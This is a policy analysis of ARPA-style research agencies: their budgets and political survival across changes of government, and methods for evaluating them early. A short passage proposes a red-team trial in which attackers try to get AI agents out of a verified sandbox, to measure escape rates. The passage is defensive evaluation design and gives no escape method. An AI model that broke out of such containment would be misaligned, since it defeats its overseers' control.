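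How much DARPA benefits from having a buyer in the military is just as hard to establish. Someone with access to its records could compare programs that a military service helped fund with programs that none did. But that comparison could mislead, because the services probably funded the projects that already looked most promising.

### Who might use research on AI safety

The financing gap that worries Bonvillian, as well as Paschkewitz and Patt, is worst for hardware. It matters much less for AI safety, because a verified program doesn't need a factory. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, offered prizes for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Anyone who runs that software can benefit from the repairs without signing a contract with the Pentagon.

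Someone still has to want the tool. Renaissance Philanthropy's checklist for planning adoption covers who has the authority to approve adoption, what constraints they face, where they can try the product, who pays for the next stage and who takes over when the program ends. Who will take over the Safeguarded AI toolkit is still an open question, and the other answers depend on the user.

AI companies could adopt results fastest, because a company that wanted a verified sandbox for its AI agents could install one without outside permission. It would first want to know how much the sandbox slows the agents down, whether it works with the company's existing software, and how long a new proof takes after each update. The most useful trial would run the same agents in the old sandbox and the new one, let skilled attackers try to get them out, and compare how often they escape and how much time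 and money each sandbox takes. The company also needs an incentive, since much of the benefit of containing an agent goes to people outside the company. Commercial reasons alone might lead it to adopt a tool that also makes its models write better code, but it may not adopt a tool that only restricts them unless a law or an important customer requires it.

A regulator would mostly have to decide whether a company's proof counts as evidence. It would need the legal power to accept or require one, and a proof checker from outside the company. Checking the proof is easier than checking its assumptions. For that, the regulator would need staff who can judge whether the specification covers the right dangers, and records of how well the world model has predicted the real system's behavior. Otherwise it could approve a controller whose proof is valid but relies on a faulty world model. Researchers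 would benefit from asking regulators early what evidence they would accept, as ARPA-H does with the Food and Drug Administration.

Operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals have the most to lose from a failure, so they would probably be the slowest to adopt anything that controls equipment. A grid operator might run a new controller beside the old one for a year, letting it only make recommendations, and compare how the two handle storms and equipment faults. It would also want a manual fallback and a supplier that will still be fixing problems in ten years. A verified firewall is an easier purchase because the operator can remove it if it causes trouble.

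Some of these operators are public bodies, so governments could supply the missing buyer. Britain's National Health Service, for example, could promise to buy verified software for its hospitals if the software withstood an agreed set of attacks and didn't disrupt the hospitals' work. ARIA would then have a customer like DARPA's for at least one kind of product. If the history of stealth aircraft is a guide, ARIA would also need a minister willing to make a reluctant health service keep its promise.

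## How the agencies have fared when governments change

ARPA-style programs usually run for three to five years, so many start under one government and finish under another. The new ministers didn't hire the program managers and may never have wanted the agency. They can try to close it, cut its budget, replace its director or tell it to work on something else.

### ARPA-E: four abolition proposals, then cuts

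President George W. Bush signed the law that created ARPA-E in 2007, but he thought companies should pay for that kind of work. The agency had no money until the 2009 stimulus package, under Barack Obama.

Donald Trump's first administration also wanted to leave the work to companies. It proposed abolishing ARPA-E in all four of its budget requests, for fiscal 2018 to 2021. Congress refused every time, and raised the agency's funding from $306 million in fiscal 2017 to $427 million in fiscal 2021. Republicans controlled both houses for the first two of those budgets, so opposition from Democrats doesn't fully explain the refusals.

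In his second term Trump has asked Congress to shrink ARPA-E rather than eliminate it, and has had more success. Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?* puts the cut he requested for fiscal 2026 at 57 percent. ASME's *House Appropriators Markup FY26 Spending Packages* reports that the House bill provided $350 million, $110 million less than the year before. Congress enacted the $350 million in January 2026.

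e-mc2.gr's *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts to NSF, NASA* reported that Congress was about to reject most of Trump's cuts to research but was "more amenable" to cutting ARPA-E. Congress planned a small increase for the Energy Department's Office of Science, which Trump had wanted to cut by more than $1 billion.

For fiscal 2027, Trump requested $200 million for ARPA-E, and the House Appropriations Committee approved $300 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). If Congress enacted the committee's figure, the agency would have lost about a third of its budget in two years. The table compares these requests with those for ARPA-H and DARPA. IARPA's budget is secret.

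| Agency and fiscal year | Budget before | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E, 2018–2021 | $306m | Abolition, every year | Raised it to $427m by 2021 |
| ARPA-E, 2026 | $460m | About $200m | Enacted $350m |
| ARPA-E, 2027 | $350m | $200m | House committee approved $300m |
| ARPA-H, 2026 | $1.5bn | $945m | Enacted $1.5bn |
| ARPA-H, 2027 | $1.5bn | $945m | – |
| DARPA, 2027 | $4.79bn | $5.04bn | – |

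By June 2026, Congress was already behind schedule on the 2027 budgets. Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations More Delays Expected* attributed the delay partly to uncertainty about the cost of the conflict in Iran.

The administration's 2027 request would also have ARPA-E concentrate on AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, and no longer prioritize electrification or cutting emissions, according to ASME's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*. Reducing greenhouse gas emissions is still one of the goals Congress set for the agency in law. If the materials scientist proposed her kilnless cement there now, she would do better to emphasize its price than its lower emissions.

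### ARPA-H: the budget survived and the director didn't

In February 2025, weeks after taking office, the Trump administration dismissed ARPA-H's first director, Renee Wegrzyn, whom Joe Biden had appointed. The heads of DARPA and ARPA-E also usually change with the president, but losing Wegrzyn was probably more disruptive because ARPA-H was less than three years old and she had recruited its first program managers.

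The White House requested $945 million for ARPA-H for fiscal 2026, according to *ARPA-H Holds $1.5 Billion Budget, Bets Big on AI and Longevity* (Griffin, 2026). Congress instead kept the agency's budget at $1.5 billion, in a package that Trump signed on 3 February 2026, according to *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations* (Chun).

Although ARPA-H's budget was stable, Griffin reports that the agency laid off at least 15 people early that same month and ended several programs, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care. The areas that were growing, such as chronic disease and longevity, fitted the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda. Griffin's short news item is thin evidence, and ARPA-style agencies are supposed to end programs that miss their targets. Managers may have ended these programs for that reason,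 or officials may have ended them because a previous government had started them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

At least the NITRO program on osteoarthritis, which began under Biden, carried on with the same manager.

ARPA-H's place in the health department has also been disputed. The American Association of Immunologists objected to a plan to move the agency into a proposed new office because it thought the move could threaten the agency's "nimbleness and independence". It also asked for a modest increase in the agency's budget after three years of flat funding.

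The 2027 request shows how little an agency can do for itself in such a dispute. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) claims that the agency fills a gap "that no other agency in HHS, or anywhere in government, can address", but asks for 37 percent less money, because American agencies have to defend the president's budget even if they would have preferred a different one. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) says Congress is unlikely to adopt the health request unchanged.

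### IARPA inside a shrinking office

IARPA has survived every change of president since 2006, but its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has become a target in Trump's second term. Trump and many Republicans in Congress think ODNI has grown far beyond its purpose of coordinating the spy agencies. It had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half as many by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). In June 2025, Senator Cotton's office announced a bill to cap ODNI's full-time staff at 650.

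IARPA's share of the lost jobs is not public, but the agency was still starting new activities in 2026. Its five AI programs came out in April, and in July it opened an online marketplace to match companies with intelligence agencies' needs (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

A change in IARPA's instructions may matter more than the staff cuts. In August 2025, ODNI announced that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had told IARPA to invest in solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might never be relevant. IARPA's 2026 programs fit that order. According to Smith, IARPA's director, Russell Miller, described the agency as the entry point for the intelligence agencies' technology needs, with a focus on commercial innovation.

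The ARPA model suits young technologies, and companies already have good reasons to sell the government nearly finished ones. A spy agency can reasonably want tools it can use soon, but the ACE forecasting tournament would be hard to justify as a fix for a near-term gap because it ran for four years to find out which methods worked at all.

IARPA could also lose some of its customers to the cuts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies and would be a natural user of better forecasting methods, has lost about 20 people. Gabbard also closed the council's long-range forecasting group, which she accused of pushing a political agenda.

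The Senate Intelligence Committee has been kinder to IARPA than to its neighbors. Its bill for fiscal 2027 would abolish several ODNI posts and offices, including one called the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill leaves IARPA alone and gives it two new subjects to research:

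- how the agencies' own use of AI could help to escalate a conflict by accident
- what new weaknesses could appear when an adversary's AI systems interact with theirs.

Both are closer to AI safety than anything IARPA announced in April. As of August 2026, the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill.

### HSARPA and ARPA-I: laws without much of an agency

Congress created the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) in 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Code's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency* gives it an "Acceleration Fund" for research on detecting, preventing and recovering from threats, particularly terrorism. On paper, HSARPA was a close copy of DARPA, with in-house buyers such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service.

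HSARPA's position in the department was weaker. According to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), HSARPA's director reports to the under secretary for science, who can reorganize the science directorate around the agency. By the late 2000s, HSARPA was one of three investment portfolios that the directorate coordinated with six technical divisions, according to the National Academies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* describes the directorate, which had $932.6 million in fiscal 2009, as consisting mainly of the six divisions. So HSARPA had lost its central place while the Bush administration, which created it, was still in office.

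In 2016 DHS's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency* still named a director for the agency (HSARPA) and promised both "revolutionary changes" and "front-line products" for the department's own services. The department later dropped HSARPA from its structure, apparently through reorganization rather than repeal. The section that created the agency was still in the US Code in September 2026.

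ARPA-I, the agency for infrastructure, has hardly begun. Congress authorized it in November 2021 in Biden's infrastructure law and first funded it in the fiscal 2023 budget, with about $3 million, roughly the cost of one average ARPA-E project.

The case for ARPA-I was good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Applying ARPA-I* says that the United States spends more than 50 times as much on research into vehicles as on research into the infrastructure they use, because the benefits of better roads go mostly to the public. ARPA-I's buyers would be the states, counties and cities that own the roads and bridges. But a law that authorizes an agency doesn't oblige Congress to pay for it. ARPA-E also waited two years for funding, until a new president and a financial crisis changed the budget, and nothing similar has happened for ARPA-I.

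### ARIA and SPRIND: no hostile government yet

ARIA was the project of Boris Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings, and both had left Downing Street before it opened in January 2023. Johnson's Conservative successors kept it, and so did Labour after winning the July 2024 election. Labour had supported the idea in opposition. Chi Onwurah, who spoke for the party on the bill to create ARIA, mainly wanted a clearer mission and more openness. She now questions ARIA's leaders as a committee chair.

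The Act that gives ARIA its other freedoms also protects it from early closure. Ministers can dissolve the agency by regulation, but not before February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. This gives program managers some assurance that the agency will exist for as long as their programs do.

The protection has large gaps. Parliament can repeal any Act by an ordinary majority, so the ten-year rule stops a minister from acting alone but not a government that has the votes. Ministers also decide how much money ARIA gets, and the Act sets no minimum. They could leave the agency legally intact with almost nothing to spend, much as Congress has left ARPA-I. Contracts that ARIA has already signed offer some short-term protection, since a government would find it harder to break them than to refuse money for new programs.

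Ministers can also influence ARIA through its chair, and Matt Clifford's resignation has given the Labour government its first chance to choose one. ARIA has had three sponsoring ministries since Parliament passed the Act, and civil servants in each have had to learn why they shouldn't ask it the questions they ask every other public body.

ARIA hasn't yet faced a shrinking government research budget. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the science minister, Patrick Vallance, called the government's research settlement the biggest ever. Even so, peers had received many letters from scientists worried about cuts, especially in physics and astronomy. Vallance said that one research council had overspent on its facilities, and that in earlier years the other councils had covered such overspending. ARIA is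 outside that system, so it doesn't have to cover a council's overspending, but a government short of money could still cut ARIA's grant directly.

SPRIND has operated under three German coalition governments. Angela Merkel's coalition founded it in 2019, Olaf Scholz's passed the SPRIND Freedom Act in 2023, and Friedrich Merz's took office in May 2025. Rafael Laguna, its director from the start, still led it when the Act passed, and by then each reported budget had been larger than the last.

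SPRIND's record across three coalitions is less impressive than it sounds, because at least one of its founding parties has always been in government. The Social Democrats have been in all three coalitions, and the Christian Democrats in two, under Merkel and Merz. The AfD's questions to the government suggest that it might scrutinize SPRIND more closely, though opposition parties routinely ask such questions.

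### Four explanations and the cases against them

**Protection in statute.** A law can stop a minister from closing an agency quickly, which is what ARIA's founders wanted. But HSARPA has disappeared despite having had a law for more than twenty years, and ARPA-I has a law but very little else. An agency can also survive without its own law, as SPRIND, a state-owned company, did through its first change of coalition in 2021. ARIA's survival is not evidence that its ten-year rule works, because no government has tried to close it.

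**Support in the legislature** best explains the American budgets. Congress saved ARPA-E from abolition four times and kept ARPA-H's $1.5 billion. The explanation is partly circular, though, because Congress sets those budgets, and a vote to fund an agency is the main sign of support for it. It also doesn't explain why Congress changed its mind about ARPA-E. Republicans controlled both houses in 2018, when ARPA-E's budget rose, and again in early 2026, when it fell.

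Money from Congress also doesn't protect an agency's independence. ARPA-H lost its director and several programs even though its budget wasn't cut. IARPA had supporters on the Senate committee and still had to turn from long-term research to near-term problems. This is a serious weakness for the ARPA model, because a manager can't plan a five-year program if the subjects change with each government. In Britain, where a government with a majority nearly always gets its budget through Parliament, backbench support would not stop a determined minister from cutting ARIA's funding.

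Legislators might defend an agency that pays for research in their home districts, but the geographic spread of projects can't explain why Congress first raised ARPA-E's budget and then cut it. ARPA-E had spread its projects widely by 2018 and even more widely by 2026. ARPA-H also works in several places. It has offices in Washington, Dallas, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the five original teams in its NITRO program were led from five different states.

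The sums are also small. If ARPA-E divided its $350 million evenly among the 435 House districts, each would get about $800,000. Members can get money for their districts more directly by requesting an earmark for a named local project. The House committee's bill for 2027 contains 71 earmarks for water projects worth $859 million, nearly three times what it gives ARPA-E. The median water project run by the Army Corps of Engineers gets a little over $2 million. Earmarks were largely banned during Trump's first term, so ARPA-E may have been more useful to members then, but this is speculation.

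ARIA is the clearest counterexample. Labour kept the agency even though its funding is concentrated in and around London, which has annoyed MPs from elsewhere.

Trump asked for more money for DARPA and much less for ARPA-E, although the two agencies work in similar ways. The obvious difference is that ARPA-E's work is tied to climate policy, which is politically contested. Within the energy budget, the programs closest to climate policy fared worst. Research on wind, solar and hydrogen received $480 million in fiscal 2026, and both the administration and the House committee proposed no funding for it in 2027. ARPA-E, which funds a broader mix of research, would keep most of its money under the committee's bill.

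An agency's distance from political disputes explains what presidents ask for fairly well, but it is worse at predicting what happens to the agency. ARPA-E was just as close to climate policy in 2018, when Congress gave it more money. ARPA-H's work on arthritis and other diseases is uncontroversial, yet the White House tried to cut its budget by 37 percent. ARIA funds experiments related to cooling the climate, which are far more controversial than most of ARPA-E's battery research, but governments of two parties have left it alone. IARPA's research caused no political dispute, but its parent office did, so the parent's distance from politics may matter too.

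ARPA-I's political exposure is harder to judge. Safer roads are an uncontroversial goal, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the Biden administration also counted on the agency to help it reach net-zero emissions by 2050. In the same document, the Federation advises ARPAs to "stay above the political fray".

HSARPA fits none of the four explanations. Congress established it by law and never repealed that law. It worked on preventing terrorism, which both parties wanted. But unlike the directors of ARPA-E and ARPA-H, its director did not report to the head of the department, so an under secretary could rearrange the agency without anyone having to defend abolishing it. One case is weak evidence that this reporting line matters, but a government founding a new ARPA could easily include it.

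## Judging an agency before its results are in

Ministers usually have to set an ARPA-style agency's budget long before anyone knows whether its programs worked. In late 2025 Britain's chancellor promised ARIA £1.2 billion over four years (Grove 2026, *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*). None of ARIA's programs had run its full course by then. At that stage an evaluator can check how the agency makes decisions and save evidence that would otherwise disappear, but can't tell whether the money will produce a breakthrough.

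### Why early results are weak evidence

The UK Space Agency warns in its evaluation strategy that a project's effects can take 10 to 20 years to appear. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, gave MPs the example of mRNA technology, which DARPA funded. Researchers needed a few years to find the first evidence of a medical use, and about a decade passed before the pandemic made the technology valuable. An evaluation in year five would have found a promising technique that almost nobody used.

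Major successes are also rare. If each of an agency's ten programs has an independent 10 percent chance of a major success, the agency has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of having none. If the chance per program is only 5 percent, the chance of having none is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). Having no successes is therefore less than twice as likely at the worse agency, so it is a poor reason to close an agency. Having exactly one success is even less informative, since the chance of that is 39 percent at the better agency and 32 percent at the worse one.

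An evaluator needs about 150 programs from an agency to tell a 10 percent success rate from a 5 percent one, with an 80 percent chance of recognizing the better agency and a 5 percent chance of wrongly crediting the worse one. ARIA had 15 programs in March 2026 and had approved eight in the previous year. At that pace it would approve its 150th in about 2043, and the evaluator would still have to wait for the results.

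Nobody knows how often an ordinary funder would succeed, so the 5 percent rate in this calculation is an assumption. If the evaluator had to estimate both rates by comparing two agencies, she would need about 340 programs from each.

Common events are much easier to study than rare ones. Telling a 50 percent rate from a 30 percent rate takes only about 35 cases, and ARIA supports more than 200 teams. Teams in the same program share a goal and a manager, so they aren't fully independent and may all fail for the same reason. But an evaluator can still learn a fair amount within a few years from, for example, how often teams build a working prototype or how often managers change a project.

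A success also doesn't prove that the agency was necessary. Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, asked Grove whether DARPA had "pushed the technology faster than it would otherwise have gone". He pointed out that Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently developed packet switching, the technique behind ARPANET. This is good evidence that the idea would have existed without DARPA, but weaker evidence that someone else would have paid for a working network at the same time.

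UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has the same problem. It notes in its evaluation strategy that it doesn't allocate money randomly, so experiments are often impossible. Instead, it often prefers "theory-based" methods, in which evaluators write down how a grant should lead to a benefit and check each step. This can reveal where a program failed. But it may not show whether the grant made a difference, because every step can go as planned in a project that another funder would have supported anyway.

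Most early evidence comes from the agencies, which choose their own examples. In its 2025–26 annual report, ARIA describes a team that developed a battery for Arctic instruments in three months with help from Amodo Design, an engineering firm that ARIA pays to support its researchers. ARIA writes that this could have taken "up to four years" under traditional funding and calls the difference tenfold, though four years is sixteen times as long as three months. Elsewhere in the report, ARIA estimates that Amodo saves its teams up to 12 months, but the saving in this example would be up to 45. The battery may well have arrived sooner than it otherwise would have, but the four years are an estimate, and Amodo supports more than 55 teams, so one case provides little evidence about the others.

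### How ARIA measures itself

ARIA's stated measure of success is the number of lives, industries and communities that its work transforms, which nobody can count yet. In the meantime, it looks for three conditions that it thinks make breakthroughs more likely. ARIA's *Building for breakthroughs* (2025), its corporate plan, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Capabilities** are new discoveries and methods, and first-of-a-kind demonstrations.
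- **Communities** are new networks of people and new areas of research.
- **Capital** is new investment in British research, including new companies and products.

These are sensible things to look for, but some of ARIA's evidence doesn't match its definitions. Under capabilities, it listed interest from foreign governments, attention at a leading AI conference, and a prize that the XPRIZE organization was raising money for. All three are signs of attention rather than new technical abilities. Under capital, ARIA included the share of its own research money that went to startups and industry, which is a choice about public spending. It also listed the new British offices of American investors, which are closer to what it says it wants to measure.

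The counts are also hard to compare over time. In its 2025 plan, ARIA credited its funding with eight new startups. Gur told MPs in September 2025 that there were "seven or so". In February 2026 Pippy James, then ARIA's chief product officer, told Grove that ARIA had created 15 companies and that nine more had set up a British headquarters. Without a published definition, readers can't tell whether the number of startups doubled in five months or Gur and James were counting different things.

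ARIA reviews its programs annually and has new benchmarks for comparing projects. Both are meant to guide future investment and catch slow progress, but ARIA's annual report doesn't include the criteria or the results. ARIA does report that it responded to 96 percent of teams' quarterly reports within 30 working days, which measures how well it handles administration.

Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, gave the clearest test of failure when he told MPs that if nobody else wants to take over a program's work after three to five years, "then that is a failure". An evaluator could check this, and the test would prevent ARIA from supporting the same teams indefinitely. But it would be too harsh on research that mostly benefits the public, which may be valuable and still have no obvious next funder.

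ARIA's sponsoring ministry doesn't appear to have published a plan for evaluating it. Other parts of government are stricter. The Cabinet Office, for instance, requires an evaluation plan with every spending proposal that goes to its investment committee. Ministers won't require this of ARIA, because the government approved a single business case for the whole agency. But ARIA could adopt the rule itself, without losing any independence, by refusing to approve a program until the program's director has written down how to judge it later.

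ARIA's critics want different things. George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister who supported its creation, told Grove that the agency should answer to ministers and Parliament for its "strategy, criteria and performance". He wants its leaders to appear before committees but says he doesn't want ministers to control its projects. Kealey would go further, and called it "quite extraordinary" that the government had set up ARIA without attempting a cost-benefit model.

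Freeman's request is reasonable, and ARIA already partly meets it, since its leaders appear before committees. Kealey's is harder to satisfy because a cost-benefit model for ARIA would depend almost entirely on the assumed chance and value of a rare success. An official could get nearly any answer by changing those two numbers.

Some people would measure less. When Parliament was considering the bill to create ARIA, a Professor Glover told the committee examining it that "maybe we should not try" to measure success in the early years, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, but she suggested looking at how many people apply, where they come from and how much of the research crosses disciplines. *R&D Moonshot*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, recommends concentrating early on leading indicators and the agency's processes. Both suggestions would allow a serious evaluation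 later, provided that ARIA keeps the necessary records.

### Six methods and their limits

Checks on how managers use their powers can start almost immediately. An evaluator can count how often managers overruled reviewers, rewrote milestones or moved money, as Goldstein and Kearney did for some of these decisions at ARPA-E. The counts show whether the agency behaves differently from an ordinary funder, but not whether it behaves better, because a manager can use all her powers and still choose badly.

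Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as energy secretary, told Grove that a project might depend on four things working, of which one or two were crucial. ARPA-E wanted teams to start with the crucial ones. An evaluator could use dated progress reports to check whether teams did so and whether the manager acted on the results. This would be much more useful than counting the manager's review meetings.

**Near-miss comparisons** give a better estimate of the funding's effect. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied the US Energy Department's grants for small businesses by comparing applicants that officials had ranked just above the cutoff with those just below it. Winning an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital.

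An ARPA-style agency has no score cutoff for funding if its managers can ignore the scores. However, a manager could create a cutoff by writing down, on the day she chooses her teams, which other proposals she would have funded with a little more money. Those teams would be a fairer comparison group for the funded teams than all the rejected applicants. The method would still only measure what funding does for borderline teams, and the agency's top choices may benefit more or less.

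**Follow-on investment** is the measure agencies like best. Chu said it was "the only thing we could point to, in spades" when ARPA-E was young. Grove counts $1.8 billion in private funding from 2009 to 2016, and Chu thought this record helped ARPA-E survive Trump's attempts to abolish it.

But Chu's explanation for the private investment weakens it as evidence that ARPA-E chose well. He thought that venture capitalists were "not actually well equipped to evaluate technology" and relied on ARPA-E's scientists to do it for them. If so, their investments aren't independent evidence, because they were partly copying the agency's choices. Kealey raises the opposite worry, that companies will take public money for research they would have paid for themselves, and cites evidence from Germany. Adding up private investment can't show whether either of them is right. An evaluator would have to follow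 similar companies that the agency turned down.

**Expert scoring of a portfolio** can cover work that hasn't led to a patent or a company. A panel rates all the projects at once, for progress and for how much would change if they succeeded. SPRIND's Challenge juries do something similar at the end of each stage.

Expert panels tend to mark down unusual ideas, which is one of the problems the ARPA model is supposed to solve. They may also be swayed by an agency's name. Mixing in projects from other funders and hiding who paid for each would help, though specialists in a small field would recognize some of them. Panels should publish the spread of scores as well as the average, so that projects that divided the experts don't look mediocre.

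An agency can test a manager's judgment by recording her forecasts in advance. IARPA's ACE tournament showed that people can score forecasts of world events fairly, and an agency could do the same with its own milestones. If a manager gives each of 20 independent milestones a 30 percent chance, she should expect about six successes. One success or none would suggest that she was too optimistic, and 12 or more would suggest that the milestones were easier than she thought. If her estimates are right, each of these outcomes has less than a 1 percent chance of happening.

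A recorded forecast also makes a change of plan easier to assess. A numerical forecast of AI progress published in 2024 would have let outsiders check David Dalrymple's main reason for cancelling Safeguarded AI's largest award, which was that AI had progressed faster than he expected. Forecasts are less useful for the agency's largest ambitions, because nobody can score a prediction about an industry in 2045 until that year.

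**Choosing at random among proposals of similar merit** would give the strongest evidence of the funding's effects. The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 for its small research grants in the humanities and social sciences. Assessors decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the Academy then draws the winners from those at random. ARPA-style projects are far larger, but the same method could work when a manager can't tell which of several proposals is better.

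Suppose each of ARIA's 15 programs had ten such proposals and funded five of them by lot. ARIA would then have 75 funded teams to compare with 75 unfunded ones. If 30 percent of the unfunded teams and 50 percent of the funded ones built a working prototype, the comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few managers would have ten interchangeable proposals at once, because they choose teams that fit together, so reaching those numbers might take several rounds of funding.

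To test whether managers choose better than panels, an agency would have to fund a few proposals that reviewers ranked highly but the manager turned down. The early ARPA-E studies lack this comparison, and a lottery among close proposals would not provide it. Most managers would resent spending part of their budget this way. Small pilot grants might be an acceptable compromise, although a pilot can only show how a project starts.

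### When a measure becomes a target

The ability to stop weak projects is central to the ARPA model, so a ministry might reasonably want to know how many an agency stops, but managers could meet a target for that number without freeing much money. Suppose every manager had to stop 30 percent of her projects. A manager with ten projects could meet the target by closing three $200,000 pilots with $50,000 left in each, which would free $150,000. If she instead closed one $3 million project with $2 million unspent, she would free far more money but miss the target. She could also fund three weak pilots at the start so that she had something to close.

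ARIA has no such target, but Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the agency celebrates when directors rate a project red, because it means they are learning. This is a healthy attitude in a small organization. If red ratings counted toward a director's performance, they would quickly become less informative.

Researchers also respond to measures. Chu noticed that they tend to do "the stuff that is sure-fire going to work" to get a good progress report. ARPA-E tried to counter this by telling teams that a failed project wouldn't count against their next application. An agency that punished missed milestones would get easier milestones, and its managers would learn about the real problems later.

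Clifford had the same worry about the whole agency. He told peers in 2024 that such an organization might "disguise failure in order to show a higher rate of success", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

A ministry that judged ARIA mostly by the private investment it attracts could steer it toward subjects that investors already like and away from work such as its largest early program. That £81 million program aims to give warning of climate tipping points. Some people told Gur that it felt like "a gift to the world" with little benefit to Britain. He answered that insurers could use the models and that a two-person startup in the program had already attracted investment. Both may be true, but the main case for the program is that governments would know sooner about a disaster.

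The best protection against gaming is to collect figures such as the stop rate (the share of projects an agency stops) without setting targets for them, and to publish each one with another that would expose the most obvious way to game it. A stop rate is much harder to game if readers can also see how much money the stops freed and whether each team had run its most important test. An outsider could then read the files on a random sample of stopped projects and a few that continued.

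### A plan for the cement program

Suppose an agency has just approved the kilnless cement program, with $30 million for ten teams and the goal of making cement at today's price with a tenth of the emissions. The agency can record most of the evidence cheaply if it starts before the first team signs a contract, but it can't recover that evidence later. UKRI warns that if an evaluator waits for results, the staff who remember the decisions may have left. ARPA-style agencies turn over their staff by design.

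| When | What to record | What it will help to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call for proposals | The target, the smallest improvement that would still matter, and today's best price and emissions | Whether the program achieved something useful |
| On the day the manager chooses teams | All review scores, her ranking and reasons, and the next five proposals she would have funded | Whether she used her discretion, and what the funding changed |
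| When each team signs | The two tests most likely to sink the project, with a date and a cost for each | Whether teams faced the hardest problems first |
| The same week | The chance of passing each test, according to the manager and three outside experts | Whether her judgment is better than theirs |
| Every quarter | Ratings, changed milestones, money moved, and the reason for each decision | Whether she manages actively |
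| Years 3, 5 and 10 | Who uses or funds each technology, including those of the five unfunded teams | Whether the results lasted |

The first row prevents an argument at the end. If the best team cuts emissions by 60 percent instead of 90, the manager may call it a success and a critic may call it a failure, so they should agree beforehand on what a smaller cut would be worth. The manager can still change the target if circumstances change, but the original stays on file with the date and her explanation.

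The agency should plan from the start how to keep in touch with the five unfunded teams, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey five years later. It could ask for their consent in the application form and pay them a small fee for each reply. Five teams are too few to prove anything on their own, so the agency should collect the same information in every program to let an evaluator combine the data.

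A manager who predicts the results of two tests for each of ten teams makes 20 forecasts, enough to show whether she is badly overconfident. The agency should keep the forecasts sealed until each test is over, so that a team doesn't learn that its manager gives it a one-in-ten chance of passing. The forecasts should not affect her pay, because she would then have a reason to choose tests whose results she could easily predict.

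The first useful review could come after 18 months. By then the electrochemical team, for example, should know whether its electrodes corrode. If most teams have put off their hardest test and the manager has changed nothing, the agency has a problem it can still fix. If four teams have failed an important test and she has moved their remaining money to better ideas, the program is working as intended, even though it hasn't produced any cement.

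A panel could compare the work of funded and unfunded teams at the end of year three without knowing which is which. The manager will probably have left by then, and almost certainly by year ten. The agency should therefore start by setting aside money for the later reviews, perhaps 2 percent of the program's budget ($600,000), and give control of it to someone who doesn't work for the manager.
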